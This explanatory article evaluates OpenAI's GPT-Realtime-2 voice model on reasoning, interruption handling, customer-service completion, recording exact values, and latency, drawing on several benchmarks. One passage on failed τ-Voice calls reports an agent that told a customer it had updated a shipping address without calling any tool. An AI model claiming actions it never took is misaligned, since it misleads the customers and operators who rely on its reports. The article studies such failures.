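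The researchers adapted 2,931 questions from five written tests. They removed questions that relied on diagrams or required a listener to remember too much, and rewrote the rest to be spoken, for example by turning mathematical symbols into words. An AI voice then read them out. GPT-4o graded each answer three times, and the researchers used the majority grade. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its grades agreed with human judgments 97.8% of the time.

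On 115 problems from a mathematics competition, GPT-5 scored 74.8% in text and gpt-realtime scored 6.1% in speech. Yet gpt-realtime scores 83.3% on Big Bench Audio, so a model can do well on that test's puzzles and still fail almost completely at harder reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 scores 96.6% on Big Bench Audio, but we can't infer from that how many of the 115 problems it would solve.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from the way voice models answer. A text model can draft, notice a mistake and start again before anyone sees the result. A voice model of that generation had to start speaking almost at once and couldn't take back what the caller had already heard. The researchers did not prove this explanation, because the models they compared also differed in many other ways. If the explanation is right, GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning tokens address the problem by letting the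 model correct mistakes before it speaks.

Reasoning may not close the whole gap, though. On 1,000 short factual questions, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and gpt-realtime 27.4%. These questions mainly test recall, and a model usually can't work out a fact it never learned. A lookup tool would probably help more than a higher effort setting.

The researchers also found that extra thinking time barely helped the voice systems of 2025. The jump in GPT-Realtime-2's Big Bench Audio score from minimal to medium reasoning effort suggests that OpenAI has made progress on this, at least for short puzzles.

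Some newer tests come closer to comparing GPT-Realtime-2 with text models, but none includes the original GPT-5. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2 on the web tasks and games alongside two of GPT-5's successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Alibaba tested GPT-Realtime-2 on MultiChallenge, which measures how well a model follows instructions over several turns. It scored 44.32%, compared with 53.85% for Alibaba's new voice model. GPT-Realtime-2 received the questions and gave its answers in writing, so misheard words can't explain its lower score. But Alibaba was testing a competitor's product, apparently at low reasoning effort, and higher effort might have produced a better result.

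Even if GPT-Realtime-2 came from GPT-5, it might not perform as well. Lin and colleagues built a voice system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned its work into a short spoken answer. The system was more accurate than ordinary voice models but still much less accurate than text models. It also made new mistakes when the spoken answer didn't match the reasoning.

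## Can it follow people who pause, interrupt or correct themselves?

*IHBench* (2026) tests how voice agents recover from interruptions. In one example, an agent handling an insurance claim is explaining which documents to send when the caller cuts in, "Actually, it was my work address, not home." The agent has to stop talking, recognize the correction, change the address and carry on from the right place, without repeating what the caller has already heard.

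The agent has to remember what the caller said and update that when the caller makes a correction. It also has to time its own speech, by judging when to talk, wait or stop. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven voice systems. A cascaded system did best on spoken tasks, with 38 of 50 correct, but had the second-lowest score for timing.

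OpenAI says in its launch post that GPT-Realtime-2 "handles corrections or interruptions". The evidence only partly supports this. At its highest reasoning effort, the model is much better than its predecessor at sticking to a caller's instructions, but seems only modestly better at memory and corrections. Its timing is about as good as its predecessor's.

### How Scale AI tests memory and corrections

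OpenAI's evidence comes from Audio MultiChallenge, a test by Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. To build the test, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (*Audio MultiChallenge*, 2025) first had AI models talk to a voice model, look for tactics that made it fail, and turn each tactic into a short plan. People then improvised conversations with GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, often using one of these plans as a loose guide, and kept going until the model made a mistake.

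The test contains 452 English conversations of three to eight turns each, recorded by 47 speakers. The person speaks for about two minutes on average. Scale left in the hesitations, rambling and background noise. A similarly named test in OpenAI's 2025 announcement used a synthetic voice to read out written conversations, so the two tests' scores aren't comparable.

Every conversation in the test ends at a point where an earlier model failed. This makes the test much harder than an ordinary phone call, so a pass rate of 48% doesn't mean that an agent would mishandle half its callers.

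Each conversation tests one of four skills:

- **Instruction retention (120 conversations):** keep following an instruction from earlier in the conversation. Some instructions apply only in certain cases, such as changing the format of the answers once the person says a particular phrase.
- **Inference memory (132):** use an earlier detail without a reminder, such as a nut allergy when the person asks for a dessert recipe. In 42 of these conversations, the detail is in the sound and not the words. Heavy rain in the background, for example, should affect a later suggestion about what to wear.
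- **Self-coherence (83):** stand by a correct statement when the person questions it without good reason.
- **Voice editing (117):** apply the corrections people make as they speak.

People can delete a typing mistake before they send a message, but a spoken mistake stays in the recording. One customer in the paper says, "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." The agent should order six plants, not four or ten. People also change things they said several turns ago, and in the hardest conversations the customer makes several changes of both kinds before asking for a summary. If this customer had also cancelled an earlier item, an agent that listed six yuccas but kept the cancelled item would fail.

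Every model receives the same conversation up to the last turn, with the person's side as audio and the assistant's side as text, and then answers that turn. The people who recorded the conversations also wrote about four yes-or-no requirements for the answer in each one. OpenAI's o4-mini model checks the text of the reply against these requirements, and its verdicts closely match those of human graders.

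A conversation fails if any reply misses a single requirement, so many failed conversations came close to passing. The original gpt-realtime met an average of 63% of the requirements in a conversation but passed only 20% of the conversations.

This method is fair to all the models, but Scale supplies earlier replies that it has already checked, so a model doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes as it would on a real call. Gosai and colleagues suggest that these supplied replies help with instruction retention in particular, because a model can copy the way they follow the instruction. The judge also reads the model's reply rather than hearing it, so tone and pronunciation don't affect the score.

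### The gain is mostly in following instructions

The table shows results for models that answered in speech. The scores for GPT-Realtime-2 and TML-Interaction-Small come from Scale Labs, Scale's research site, as of late October 2026. Those for the two older models come from Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* page of April. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Pass rate | Conversations passed, out of 452 |
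|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, xhigh | 48.45% | 219 |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 43.36% | 196 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, effort not named | 37.61% | 170 |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 34.73% | 157 |
| gpt-realtime | 20.35% | 92 |

OpenAI announced a score "13.8% higher" than gpt-realtime-1.5's. As with Big Bench Audio, the gain is in percentage points. The pass rate rose by about 40% in relative terms, which is far too much to be chance.

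Most of the gain may depend on the xhigh setting. Scale lists a second result for GPT-Realtime-2 without naming the effort level. If that result is for low, the default, then GPT-Realtime-2 gets only 13 more conversations right than gpt-realtime-1.5 at that setting, a difference so small that it could be due to chance. The other 49 would come from xhigh, which OpenAI recommends only for complex, high-stakes work.

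The gain was also uneven across the four skills. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Scale posted that instruction retention had risen from 36.7% with gpt-realtime-1.5 to 70.8% with GPT-Realtime-2. These figures come only from the post, because Scale's leaderboard gives only overall scores. If they refer to the xhigh run, the model passed 85 of the 120 instruction conversations, up from 44, and those 41 extra passes make up about two-thirds of the total gain of 62.

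That leaves 21 extra passes among the 332 conversations that test memory, self-coherence and voice editing. The combined pass rate for these three skills rose from about 34% to about 40%. The previous upgrade, from gpt-realtime to gpt-realtime-1.5, raised it more, from about 20% to 34%. So the new model's reasoning seems to have helped it keep to a caller's rules much more than with anything else on the test.

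Scale's post also praised the model's voice editing, according to Latent Space, but gave no number. If all 21 passes were in voice editing, that score would have risen by 18 percentage points. It could have risen by more only if another skill got worse, and it may have risen by much less. The original gpt-realtime had passed 17% of the voice editing conversations.

Gosai and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which read transcripts of the conversations and answered in writing. It passed 51.2% of the 385 conversations without audio cues or interruptions and 35.8% of the other 67. Its total of 221 out of 452 is almost the same as GPT-Realtime-2's 219 in speech. "GPT-5-class" is therefore a fair description of GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh on this test, although GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because transcripts leave out audio cues such as rain and the speaker's tone.

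### Rivals on the same test

GPT-Realtime-2 ranked first among models that answer in speech when it came out, and it still did in late October. It leads TML-Interaction-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, by five points, but each score has a margin of error of about four and a half points, so the two may be equally good.

At launch, Scale had not tested strong competitors such as Grok Voice Think Fast and Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime, as *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* pointed out. Both had beaten GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio. Neither was in the top three in October. Nor were OpenAI's own later voice models, although Scale may not have tested them.

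Models that listen to the same recordings but answer in text do better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest among them in October, with 60.4%. Models are usually less accurate when they answer in speech, and Gosai and colleagues found an average loss of 2.6 points among those that could answer either way. But gpt-realtime-1.5 scored higher in speech (34.73%) than in text (29.87%), so GPT-Realtime-2 wouldn't necessarily do better in text.

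### Timing: pauses, turns, interruptions and "mm-hmm"

Artificial Analysis tests timing separately and reports a Conversational Dynamics score. It uses parts of Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests for full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Realtime-2 is turn-based, but it can take the tests because the Realtime API keeps receiving audio while the model's reply plays.

Artificial Analysis uses four parts:

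- **Pauses:** the person stops for a moment in the middle of a turn, and the model should stay quiet.
- **Turn-taking:** the person finishes, and the model should reply.
- **Interruptions:** the person cuts in with a question or a new topic, and the model should respond to it.
- **Backchannels:** the person makes a brief sound such as "mm-hmm" to show that they are listening, and the model should carry on with what it was saying.

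When a person interrupts, the model should stop talking and respond to what they said. Full-Duplex-Bench sorts reactions to an interruption into four types, as *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains. Besides this correct response, the model may continue its old answer, say that it didn't catch the words, or produce silence or something unrelated.

GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.1% at minimal effort, 95.2% at medium and 95.3% at high, while gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 95.7%. The four parts contain 770 clips in the original benchmarks, according to counts in *DiffuPlex* (2026), a paper on a different voice model. If Artificial Analysis uses all of them and weights them equally, GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal effort got about six more clips right than at high effort, and about three more than gpt-realtime-1.5. These differences are too small to guide a developer's choice of model or effort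 level.

It makes sense that reasoning adds so little here, since the API's speech detection ends the caller's turn before the model starts to reason.

GPT-Realtime-2's 96.1% was the highest score when it launched. By late November 2026 it had fallen to joint sixth of 34 models, behind one of the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 (97.3%). A high score on this test doesn't guarantee a natural conversation. The new leader, StepAudio 3 Realtime, scored 98.9% but took almost nine seconds to start speaking in Artificial Analysis's speed test.

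Artificial Analysis also leaves out two parts of the newer version, Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, that cover common situations on real calls: somebody talking in the background, and the user turning to speak to another person.

Thinking Machines Lab reported results on a fuller version of the test when it released its own model. *Built in conversational interactivity* reports an average quality score of 47.8 for GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh, compared with 77.8 for TML-Interaction-Small. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* confirms that this version included background speech, interruptions and backchannels. A competitor ran the test, and the published averages don't show which situations GPT-Realtime-2 handled poorly. Still, the result suggests that a score of 96% depends partly on which situations the tester includes.

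### A harder test of the later model, GPT-Realtime-2.1

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 (the July update) and 13 other models on 4,691 short scenes from casual conversations, meetings, interviews and customer service. Just over half of the scenes came from recordings of real people.

The researchers first checked whether the model did the right thing at the right moment, such as falling silent, and then whether its later behaviour made sense given what had happened. The second percentage in the table covers only the scenes in which the model passed the first check.

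| What the model should do (GPT-Realtime-2.1) | Right at the time | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait while the person pauses or keeps talking | 99.8% | 95.7% |
| Ignore speech meant for someone else, or a background voice, during the person's turn | 93.5% | 73.8% |
| Reply soon enough when the person finishes | 27.5% | 83.0% |
| Stop when the person interrupts | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Pick up the conversation after an interruption | 77.7% | 90.3% |
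| Keep talking through a backchannel or an unrelated voice | 57.2% | 39.3% |

In one scene, a customer describing the sofa they want asks someone else to hold a water bottle, then goes back to talking about a narrow doorway. The agent should stay silent during the aside and leave the water bottle out of its answer. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent in 93.5% of these scenes, but about a quarter of its later replies failed to leave the aside out. Overall, it handled about 69% of the scenes correctly.

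The model was worse at continuing to speak when it should have, doing so in 57.2% of those scenes, the lowest share among the four commercial models. A pause of more than half a second counted as a failure. The backchannel part of Full-Duplex-Bench may be more forgiving, since a model that stops briefly and then finishes its answer can still count as having continued. The API also cancels a reply by default when it detects any speech, which may partly explain the low score.

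Some backchannels call for a change in the answer. If a caller says "Hmm?" during a technical explanation, a good agent would switch to simpler words. Across all the models tested on this, the ones that kept talking simplified their answer only 5.7% of the time. When the caller's "yeah, yeah" meant they had understood, the models shortened the answer just 4.5% of the time.

The low score for replying is mostly due to slow responses. In two of the three kinds of scene, the model had to start speaking within half a second after the person's turn ended, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 usually takes about a second. The other commercial models also scored low, between 30% and 41%.

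The near-perfect score for waiting is also limited, because the pauses in these scenes lasted only 0.2 to 1 second. A caller looking for a policy number may need longer. The mid-sentence pauses that He and colleagues use last 1.5 seconds, which would end the caller's turn under the half-second silence setting in OpenAI's example.

Dong and colleagues also tested two things that a turn-based model isn't built to do: make listening sounds while a person talks, and interrupt to help or to warn of danger. GPT-Realtime-2.1 made listening sounds in only 0.2% of scenes. It interrupted in 8.8% of the scenes that called for it, but on average about seven seconds before the reason to interrupt was clear, so those interruptions were probably accidental.

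The researchers did not test GPT-Realtime-2, so none of these results transfers directly to it. But the two models score within half a point of each other on Conversational Dynamics at high effort, and both wait for a turn to end, so large differences would be surprising.

### Acting on a correction

The DuplexAct scenes closest to the insurance call test how a model resumes after an interruption. They cover six kinds of interruption, including a request to repeat something, a change of topic and a correction. GPT-Realtime-2.1 resumed and adapted its answer properly in about 70% of these scenes. The published results for each model don't separate corrections from the other five kinds.

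They also don't show whether an agent would have changed the address on the claim. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations of voice systems and found that only 13 checked the actions the system took or the records it changed. Many others test whether an agent stops or carries on when it should, but few check the state of the task after an interruption. An agent could acknowledge the new address, file the claim under the old one and still pass most of these tests.

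## Can it complete a task and record details exactly?

τ-Voice (τ is the Greek letter tau) tests whether a voice agent did what the caller wanted by checking the company's database after the call. If a customer asks an online shop to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct a delivery address, the database must show both changes when the call ends. An agent that exchanges the puzzle but forgets the address fails, however pleasant the conversation was.

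*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) took 278 tasks from an existing test for text agents: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. When the paper came out, three of its four authors worked for Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents to businesses.

GPT-4.1 generates what each simulated customer says, and a synthetic voice speaks it over a phone-quality line, often with a strong accent. The simulation adds traffic noise, barking dogs, coughs and short dropouts. The customers interrupt, say "mm-hmm" and sometimes say "hold on" to someone else in the room. The agents have instructions to ask customers to spell names, email addresses and ID numbers letter by letter, and to ask again if the identity check fails.

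### Scores on customer-service tasks

Artificial Analysis runs τ-Voice on many models and averages up to three attempts at each task. In June, it published the score for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model from Elon Musk's xAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The other scores in the table come from its leaderboard as of late November.

| Model and effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 52.1% |
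| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 39.8% |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 38.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | 37.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 30.8% |
| gpt-realtime (August 2025) | 30.4% |

At high effort, GPT-Realtime-2 completes about three more of the 278 tasks than gpt-realtime-1.5, a one-point lead that could easily be chance. At minimal effort, it completes about 25 fewer than at high effort and about 22 fewer than gpt-realtime-1.5, so the weakness seen in the logic puzzles appears in customer service too.

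Here too, Artificial Analysis gives no score for low effort, the default. If more reasoning doesn't lower the score, the low-effort score is between 30.8% and 37.4%, slightly or clearly below that of gpt-realtime-1.5. On this evidence, a company that switched to the new model and kept the default setting would have no reason to expect its agent to complete more tasks.

The model did much better with the airline, completing 63% of those tasks, the best result of any model at the time, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. If that figure is also for high effort, the model must have averaged about 28% to 35% on the shop and the phone company, depending on how Artificial Analysis weights the three. Airline tasks often depend on fare rules, where reasoning should help. Ray and colleagues describe the shop tasks as relying heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers,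 which an agent has to hear correctly before it can reason about them. That may explain part of the difference, although 50 airline tasks are a small sample.

The tasks also exist in text form, which allows a rough comparison with GPT-5. Ray and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed 85% of them as a text agent, and that GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54%. GPT-Realtime-2 scores well below both. Part of the gap comes from the audio, since the text agents didn't have to handle noise or accents. In the researchers' own tests, gpt-realtime-1.5 completed 49% of the tasks with clean audio and 35% with realistic audio. If realistic audio lowers GPT-Realtime-2's score by about as much, it would complete roughly 54% with clean audio, level with GPT-4.1 and about 30 points below GPT-5.

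These tasks are hard, so a low score doesn't mean that most real calls would fail. When people called GPT-Realtime-2 with simpler requests, such as booking a dental check-up, it made the right final tool call about 90% of the time.

### Scores from other testers and from version 2.0

Sierra's *τ-voice*, a blog post about the test, gives Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 a score of 67%, 15 points more than Artificial Analysis found, but both put the original gpt-realtime at about 30%. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private so that developers can't tune their models to them, and Artificial Analysis generated its own from Sierra's public descriptions. It's unclear whether the voices explain the difference. Either way, it's safer to compare models within a single tester's table.

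Artificial Analysis has since adopted version 2.0 of the test. Artificial Analysis warns in its methodology that the scores of the two versions are not comparable, because almost everything around the agent has changed:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278 (50 airline, 114 shop, 114 phone company) | 150 (50 of each) |
| Model that plays the customer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Customer voices | Seven | Two |
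| If the simulated customer contradicts its instructions | No rerun rule given | Discard the call and run it again, up to three times |

They are easy to mix up on the leaderboard. Its charts are headed "2.0", but the table below them still lists GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8%, the score Artificial Analysis published in June. The scores of newer models in the same column, such as 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, may come from a different test.

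### Why the calls fail

Simulated callers make mistakes of their own. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, criticize τ-Voice for not checking them automatically, which leaves it open whether a low score is the agent's fault or the caller's. Their own test does have such a check, and it rejected 12% of the conversations because of the simulated caller. (They work for ServiceNow, a business software company, and *EVA-Bench* presents a rival test.)

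In Ray and colleagues' study, two people reviewed 91 failed calls by hand, all from tasks that had become too difficult once agents had to do them by voice or in realistic sound. The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of the calls, and the simulated customer did in the other 14. So the criticism has some merit, but correcting for the simulated customers' mistakes would not bring the voice agents near GPT-5's 85%.

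The 91 calls are a combined total for models from OpenAI (gpt-realtime-1.5), Google and xAI. Of the 77 failures that were the agent's fault, 29 were errors of logic and 26 were errors in hearing the customer. In another 12, the agent made something up. One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool.

Identity checks caused the most trouble. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out, and an agent can't do anything else on the call until it finds the account. Some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

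Accents and interruptions lowered gpt-realtime-1.5's completion rate more than noise did. It completed 71% of the shop tasks with clean sound. Background noise alone lowered that by 4 points, accents by 11, and interruptions and other overlapping speech by 14. With all of these together, it completed 45%. The figure for accents is the least certain because, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out, the simulated customers with different accents also had different personalities, and an impatient caller may be harder to help whatever their accent.

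### Recording one value correctly

A follow-up test, *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), focuses almost entirely on the part of the call that went wrong most often. It gives voice agents 200 short tasks. In each one, the agent calls a customer whose record is missing a value, asks for it, and submits it once. The submission must match the correct value character for character. Ray works for Sierra, and Barres has moved to Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert workers.

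GPT-Realtime-2 took this test itself, at minimal and xhigh effort. There are ten kinds of value, from dates to names of medicines, with ten easy and ten hard examples of each. Each task runs three times in different conditions:

- **Regular:** an ordinary simulated call.
- **Noise-heavy:** loud background noise, sudden sounds, dropouts and muffled speech.
- **Speech-heavy:** interruptions, "mm-hmm" sounds and sentences that the caller starts again.

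The strict score counts a task only if the agent gets the value right in all three runs. The customer's voice also changes between runs, so an agent can't pass by doing well with only one speaker.

The researchers ran the whole test twice, with different instructions. The first set told the agent that the value had to be exact and that it could ask for spelling when unsure, but let it decide when and how to check. The second set required a fixed procedure: ask the customer for the value, ask for its spelling or read it back, correct any mistake, get the customer's confirmation, and only then submit it.

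| GPT-Realtime-2 | Agent decides how to check | Agent follows the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort | 15.0% (30 tasks) | 45.5% (91 tasks) |
| Xhigh effort | 20.0% (40 tasks) | 38.5% (77 tasks) |

The procedure doubled the score at xhigh and tripled it at minimal. It made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer across all the systems tested, which seems acceptable when a mistake could send a prescription to the wrong address.

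Reasoning effort mattered much less. Xhigh did better when the agent chose its own method, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it did worse when the agent had the procedure. A developer who wants accurate email addresses should therefore write better instructions before paying for more reasoning.

The strict score is low partly because the model is inconsistent. At xhigh with the procedure, it got about 75% of the values right in any one run in regular conditions. When Ray and Barres repeated that run twice under the same conditions, the model passed 103 tasks every time, passed 86 only some of the time, and failed 11 every time. It got almost every value right at least once, but a company can't know in advance which calls will go wrong.

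### First hearing and repair

At xhigh, with the agent free to choose how to check, 69% of the values it first wrote down were wrong. A high initial error rate is understandable because half of the values are deliberately hard. A human receptionist would also get many rare surnames wrong at first (the researchers didn't test human agents), but a good one would notice they were unsure, ask for the spelling and fix the mistake.

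GPT-Realtime-2 checked 66% of the values it got wrong and 50% of those it got right, so it could detect likely errors to some extent. But only 27% of the wrong values it checked ended up correct.

At these rates, the model gets 31 of 100 values right at the first attempt. It checks about 46 of the 69 wrong ones and fixes about 12, which brings the total to around 43 correct values, close to the 44.5% it actually scored in regular conditions. Of the remaining errors, it never checked about 23, and it checked more than 30 but failed to fix them.

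Failed repairs thus accounted for more of the problem than missed checks, so making the agent check more often would solve less than half of it. According to Ray and Barres, agents often repeated the same error after the customer had corrected it, or replaced it with something the customer had never said. Across the three companies' models, 35% of wrong values ended up correct when the agent both asked for the spelling and read the value back, compared with about 25% when it did only one of these and 10% when it did neither. The kinds of value may have differed between these groups, so this doesn't prove that combining the methods caused the improvement.

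A text agent passed all 200 tasks in a written version of the same test, so the voice agents' trouble lies in hearing the value correctly and fixing mistakes in it, and hardly at all in understanding what to do.

Some kinds of value are much harder than others. The scores below combine the models from all three companies when the agents chose how to check:

| Kind of value | Correct in all three conditions |
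|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes, such as vehicle identification numbers | 25% |
| Property names | 18% |
| Street addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
| Medicines | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers have a fixed form and use few symbols, so an agent can often tell when something is missing. This is harder with an email address, which can contain almost anything. Medicine names come from a limited list, but the agents didn't have it. In a real pharmacy, a tool that searches the stock list might help a great deal.

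The simulated customers were more helpful than many real ones. They spelled accurately and corrected every wrong read-back, while a real caller who is driving or looking after a child may do neither. But an ordinary call contains fewer rare values than this test, so the scores don't translate directly into an error rate for a business. The scores also don't apply to other languages, since both τ tests use only English.

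### An email address, from mistake to repair

Suppose the dental practice's agent needs Pfister's email address, which is `pfister.b@example.com`. The call below follows the steps in OpenAI's prompting guide.

| What happens | Address the agent has |
|---|---|
| Pfister says the address at normal speed. | `fister.d@example.com` |
| The agent asks for it one character at a time, and Pfister spells it. | `pfister.d@example.com` |
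| The agent reads it back letter by letter. Pfister replies that the letter after the dot is B, as in Berlin. | `pfister.b@example.com` |
| The agent reads back the whole corrected address, and Pfister confirms it. | `pfister.b@example.com` |
| The agent saves the address with a tool call. | `pfister.b@example.com` |

The spelling recovers the silent P. If the agent had skipped it and read the name back as a word, Pfister would probably have confirmed the wrong address, because "Fister" and "Pfister" sound the same. The letter-by-letter read-back then lets Pfister catch the D. On a bad line, Pfister may still hear the agent's "D" as "B", so a developer might also tell the agent to use words for letters that sound alike.

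GPT-Realtime-2 tends to go wrong in the third row. It might apologize and read out the D again, or put in the B but drop the P. Reading back the whole address, not just the new letter, gives Pfister a chance to catch either mistake.

With the D, 20 of the 21 characters in the address would have been right, but the appointment reminder would have gone to somebody else or to nobody. Common measures of speech recognition hide such errors. Bogavelli and colleagues note that a confirmation code with one wrong character can be useless and still score as almost perfect on word error rate, the usual measure.

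Mistakes also add up when a call needs several values. In a smaller trial by Ray and Barres, agents following the procedure got 75% of individual values right in calls that needed three, but got all three right in only 53% of those calls. When software checked each value as it came in and let the agent try again, the share of calls with everything correct rose from 64% to 82% among calls needing two or three values. The software compared values with the right answers, which a business usually doesn't have when it asks for a new email address. But it could do a similar check on a customer number by looking it up before the agent moves on.

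### Everyday tasks with GPT-Realtime-2.1

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2.1, not GPT-Realtime-2, on a wider range of tasks. The study comes from Centific, an AI services company, and the University of Maryland. In five settings, simulated callers need help with banking, insurance, travel, healthcare or deliveries after a company's self-service system has turned them away. In a sixth, the agent has a map and must guide a pedestrian through a city to a particular entrance.

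GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 43.3% of these conversations on average. It ranked second of five systems, behind Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 49.0%. It passed all three attempts on only 21% of tasks.

Its results varied widely by subject, from 67.4% in travel to 20.0% in banking. The bank's records were in the right state after 69% of banking calls, but a pass could also require the agent to take exactly the right actions and to give the right information or refuse the right requests. For example, an agent could correctly leave an account unchanged but give the customer the wrong reason. Walking directions went as badly as banking, with the pedestrian reaching the destination in 40% of conversations, and by a reasonably direct route in 20%.

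GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate of the five systems, 10.4%, in hearing the details callers gave to prove their identity. The rate for all five together was 17.1%.

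## How quickly does it answer, and do people like talking to it?

When Pfister asks the dental practice's agent whether Thursday is free, several steps delay the answer. The API first has to detect that Pfister has finished speaking. The audio has to travel to OpenAI and back. The model may reason before it speaks, and it takes a moment to generate the first sound. If the answer depends on the diary, the practice's software also has to search it.

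Testers usually report only part of this delay, the time to first audio. Artificial Analysis defines it as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate the first audio token of its reply, and measures it on the Big Bench Audio logic puzzles.

| Part of the delay | Does time to first audio include it? |
|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech | The definition doesn't specify |
| Network | At most the tester's own connection to OpenAI, not the caller's phone line |
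| Reasoning | Yes, if it comes before the first sound |
| Generating the first sound | Yes |
| Running tools | No, because the puzzles don't need any |

The missing parts can add a lot of delay. Turn detection alone takes half a second with OpenAI's example settings. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* estimates that audio takes 40 milliseconds to get from the caller's device to the edge of the network, and that encoding and buffering add another 85. A tool can take any length of time, depending on the developer's software.

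### How long people leave between turns

People usually leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds before they reply, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). The average varies with the language and the kind of conversation. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, where the mean gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found an average of 59 milliseconds.

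These gaps are shorter than the time people need to prepare a reply. Producing even one word takes more than 600 milliseconds, so Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict how a sentence will end and plan their answer while the other person is still talking. They estimate that someone who waited for silence before reacting would need about 550 milliseconds. GPT-Realtime-2's default turn detection waits for silence, so with the half-second setting it couldn't match the usual human gap even if the model responded instantly.

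Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more also tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one phone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and then says "Probably not." A patient who asks a slow agent about Thursday might also assume the answer is no. But this research is about conversations between people, and callers may be more patient with a machine.

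### From 2.33 seconds to 1.14

At launch, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-Realtime-2's time to first audio at 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds with high effort. It listed gpt-realtime-1.5 at 0.82 seconds, so the new model was about 0.3 seconds slower at its fastest setting and took nearly three times as long at high effort. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* called this range generally slow for live conversation, which benefits from delays below half a second. It added that the two models ahead of GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio responded faster than GPT-Realtime-2 did at high effort.

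Artificial Analysis was still reporting 2.33 seconds on June 23. By August 24 the figure for high effort was 1.14 seconds, and its leaderboard showed the same number in late November.

| Model and effort | May or June 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 1.12 s | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, medium | No figure found | 1.22 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 2.33 s | 1.14 s |
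| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 0.82 s | 0.81 s |

If the November figures are right, high effort takes almost no more time than minimal, though it solves far more of the puzzles. Medium effort is slightly slower than high, which is odd if the extra time comes from reasoning. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop. The version history in its methodology records several changes to its tests in 2026, but none to how it measures speed.

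When OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 in July, it said in *New Realtime models on the API* that improved caching had reduced p95 latency by at least 25% across its Realtime voice models. It gave no figures in seconds. The p95 latency is the delay that 95% of responses stay within, so in a call with 20 replies, about one will take longer. Callers may notice a reduction in these longest delays more than a small change in the average.

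Caching, which stores work so that the servers don't have to repeat it, is the only documented explanation for the faster time, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A 25% cut would bring 2.33 seconds down to about 1.75, not 1.14, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a p95 and the other an average. The change also applied to all of OpenAI's Realtime voice models. The times for minimal effort and for gpt-realtime-1.5 hardly moved, but Artificial Analysis may not have measured those again. Big Bench Audio also consists of short, separate questions, which probably leave little work to reuse. A long call with the same instructions throughout should benefit more.

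The other possibility is that the test now counts preambles. Time to first audio is measured up to the first sound, so "Let me work that out" would count as much as the answer. GPT-Realtime-2 produces preambles by default, and the sample instructions in OpenAI's prompting guide place them immediately before any substantial reasoning. If the model does this on the puzzles, most of its reasoning comes after the measurement ends. The effort setting would then make little difference to the result, which fits the November figures well.

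This explanation doesn't account for the 2.33 seconds at high effort in May, unless the model began to use preambles more often or Artificial Analysis changed its setup. Neither company has confirmed it. GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a smaller model that also reasons, still takes 4.28 seconds at high effort and 0.85 at minimal, so extra reasoning can lengthen the measured time. For GPT-Realtime-2, it's safest to read 1.14 seconds as the time until the agent makes a sound, which may be before it has an answer.

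### What a preamble does to the wait

Here is a possible timeline for Pfister's question about Thursday. The times are illustrative and leave out the network.

| Seconds after Pfister stops | What happens |
|---|---|
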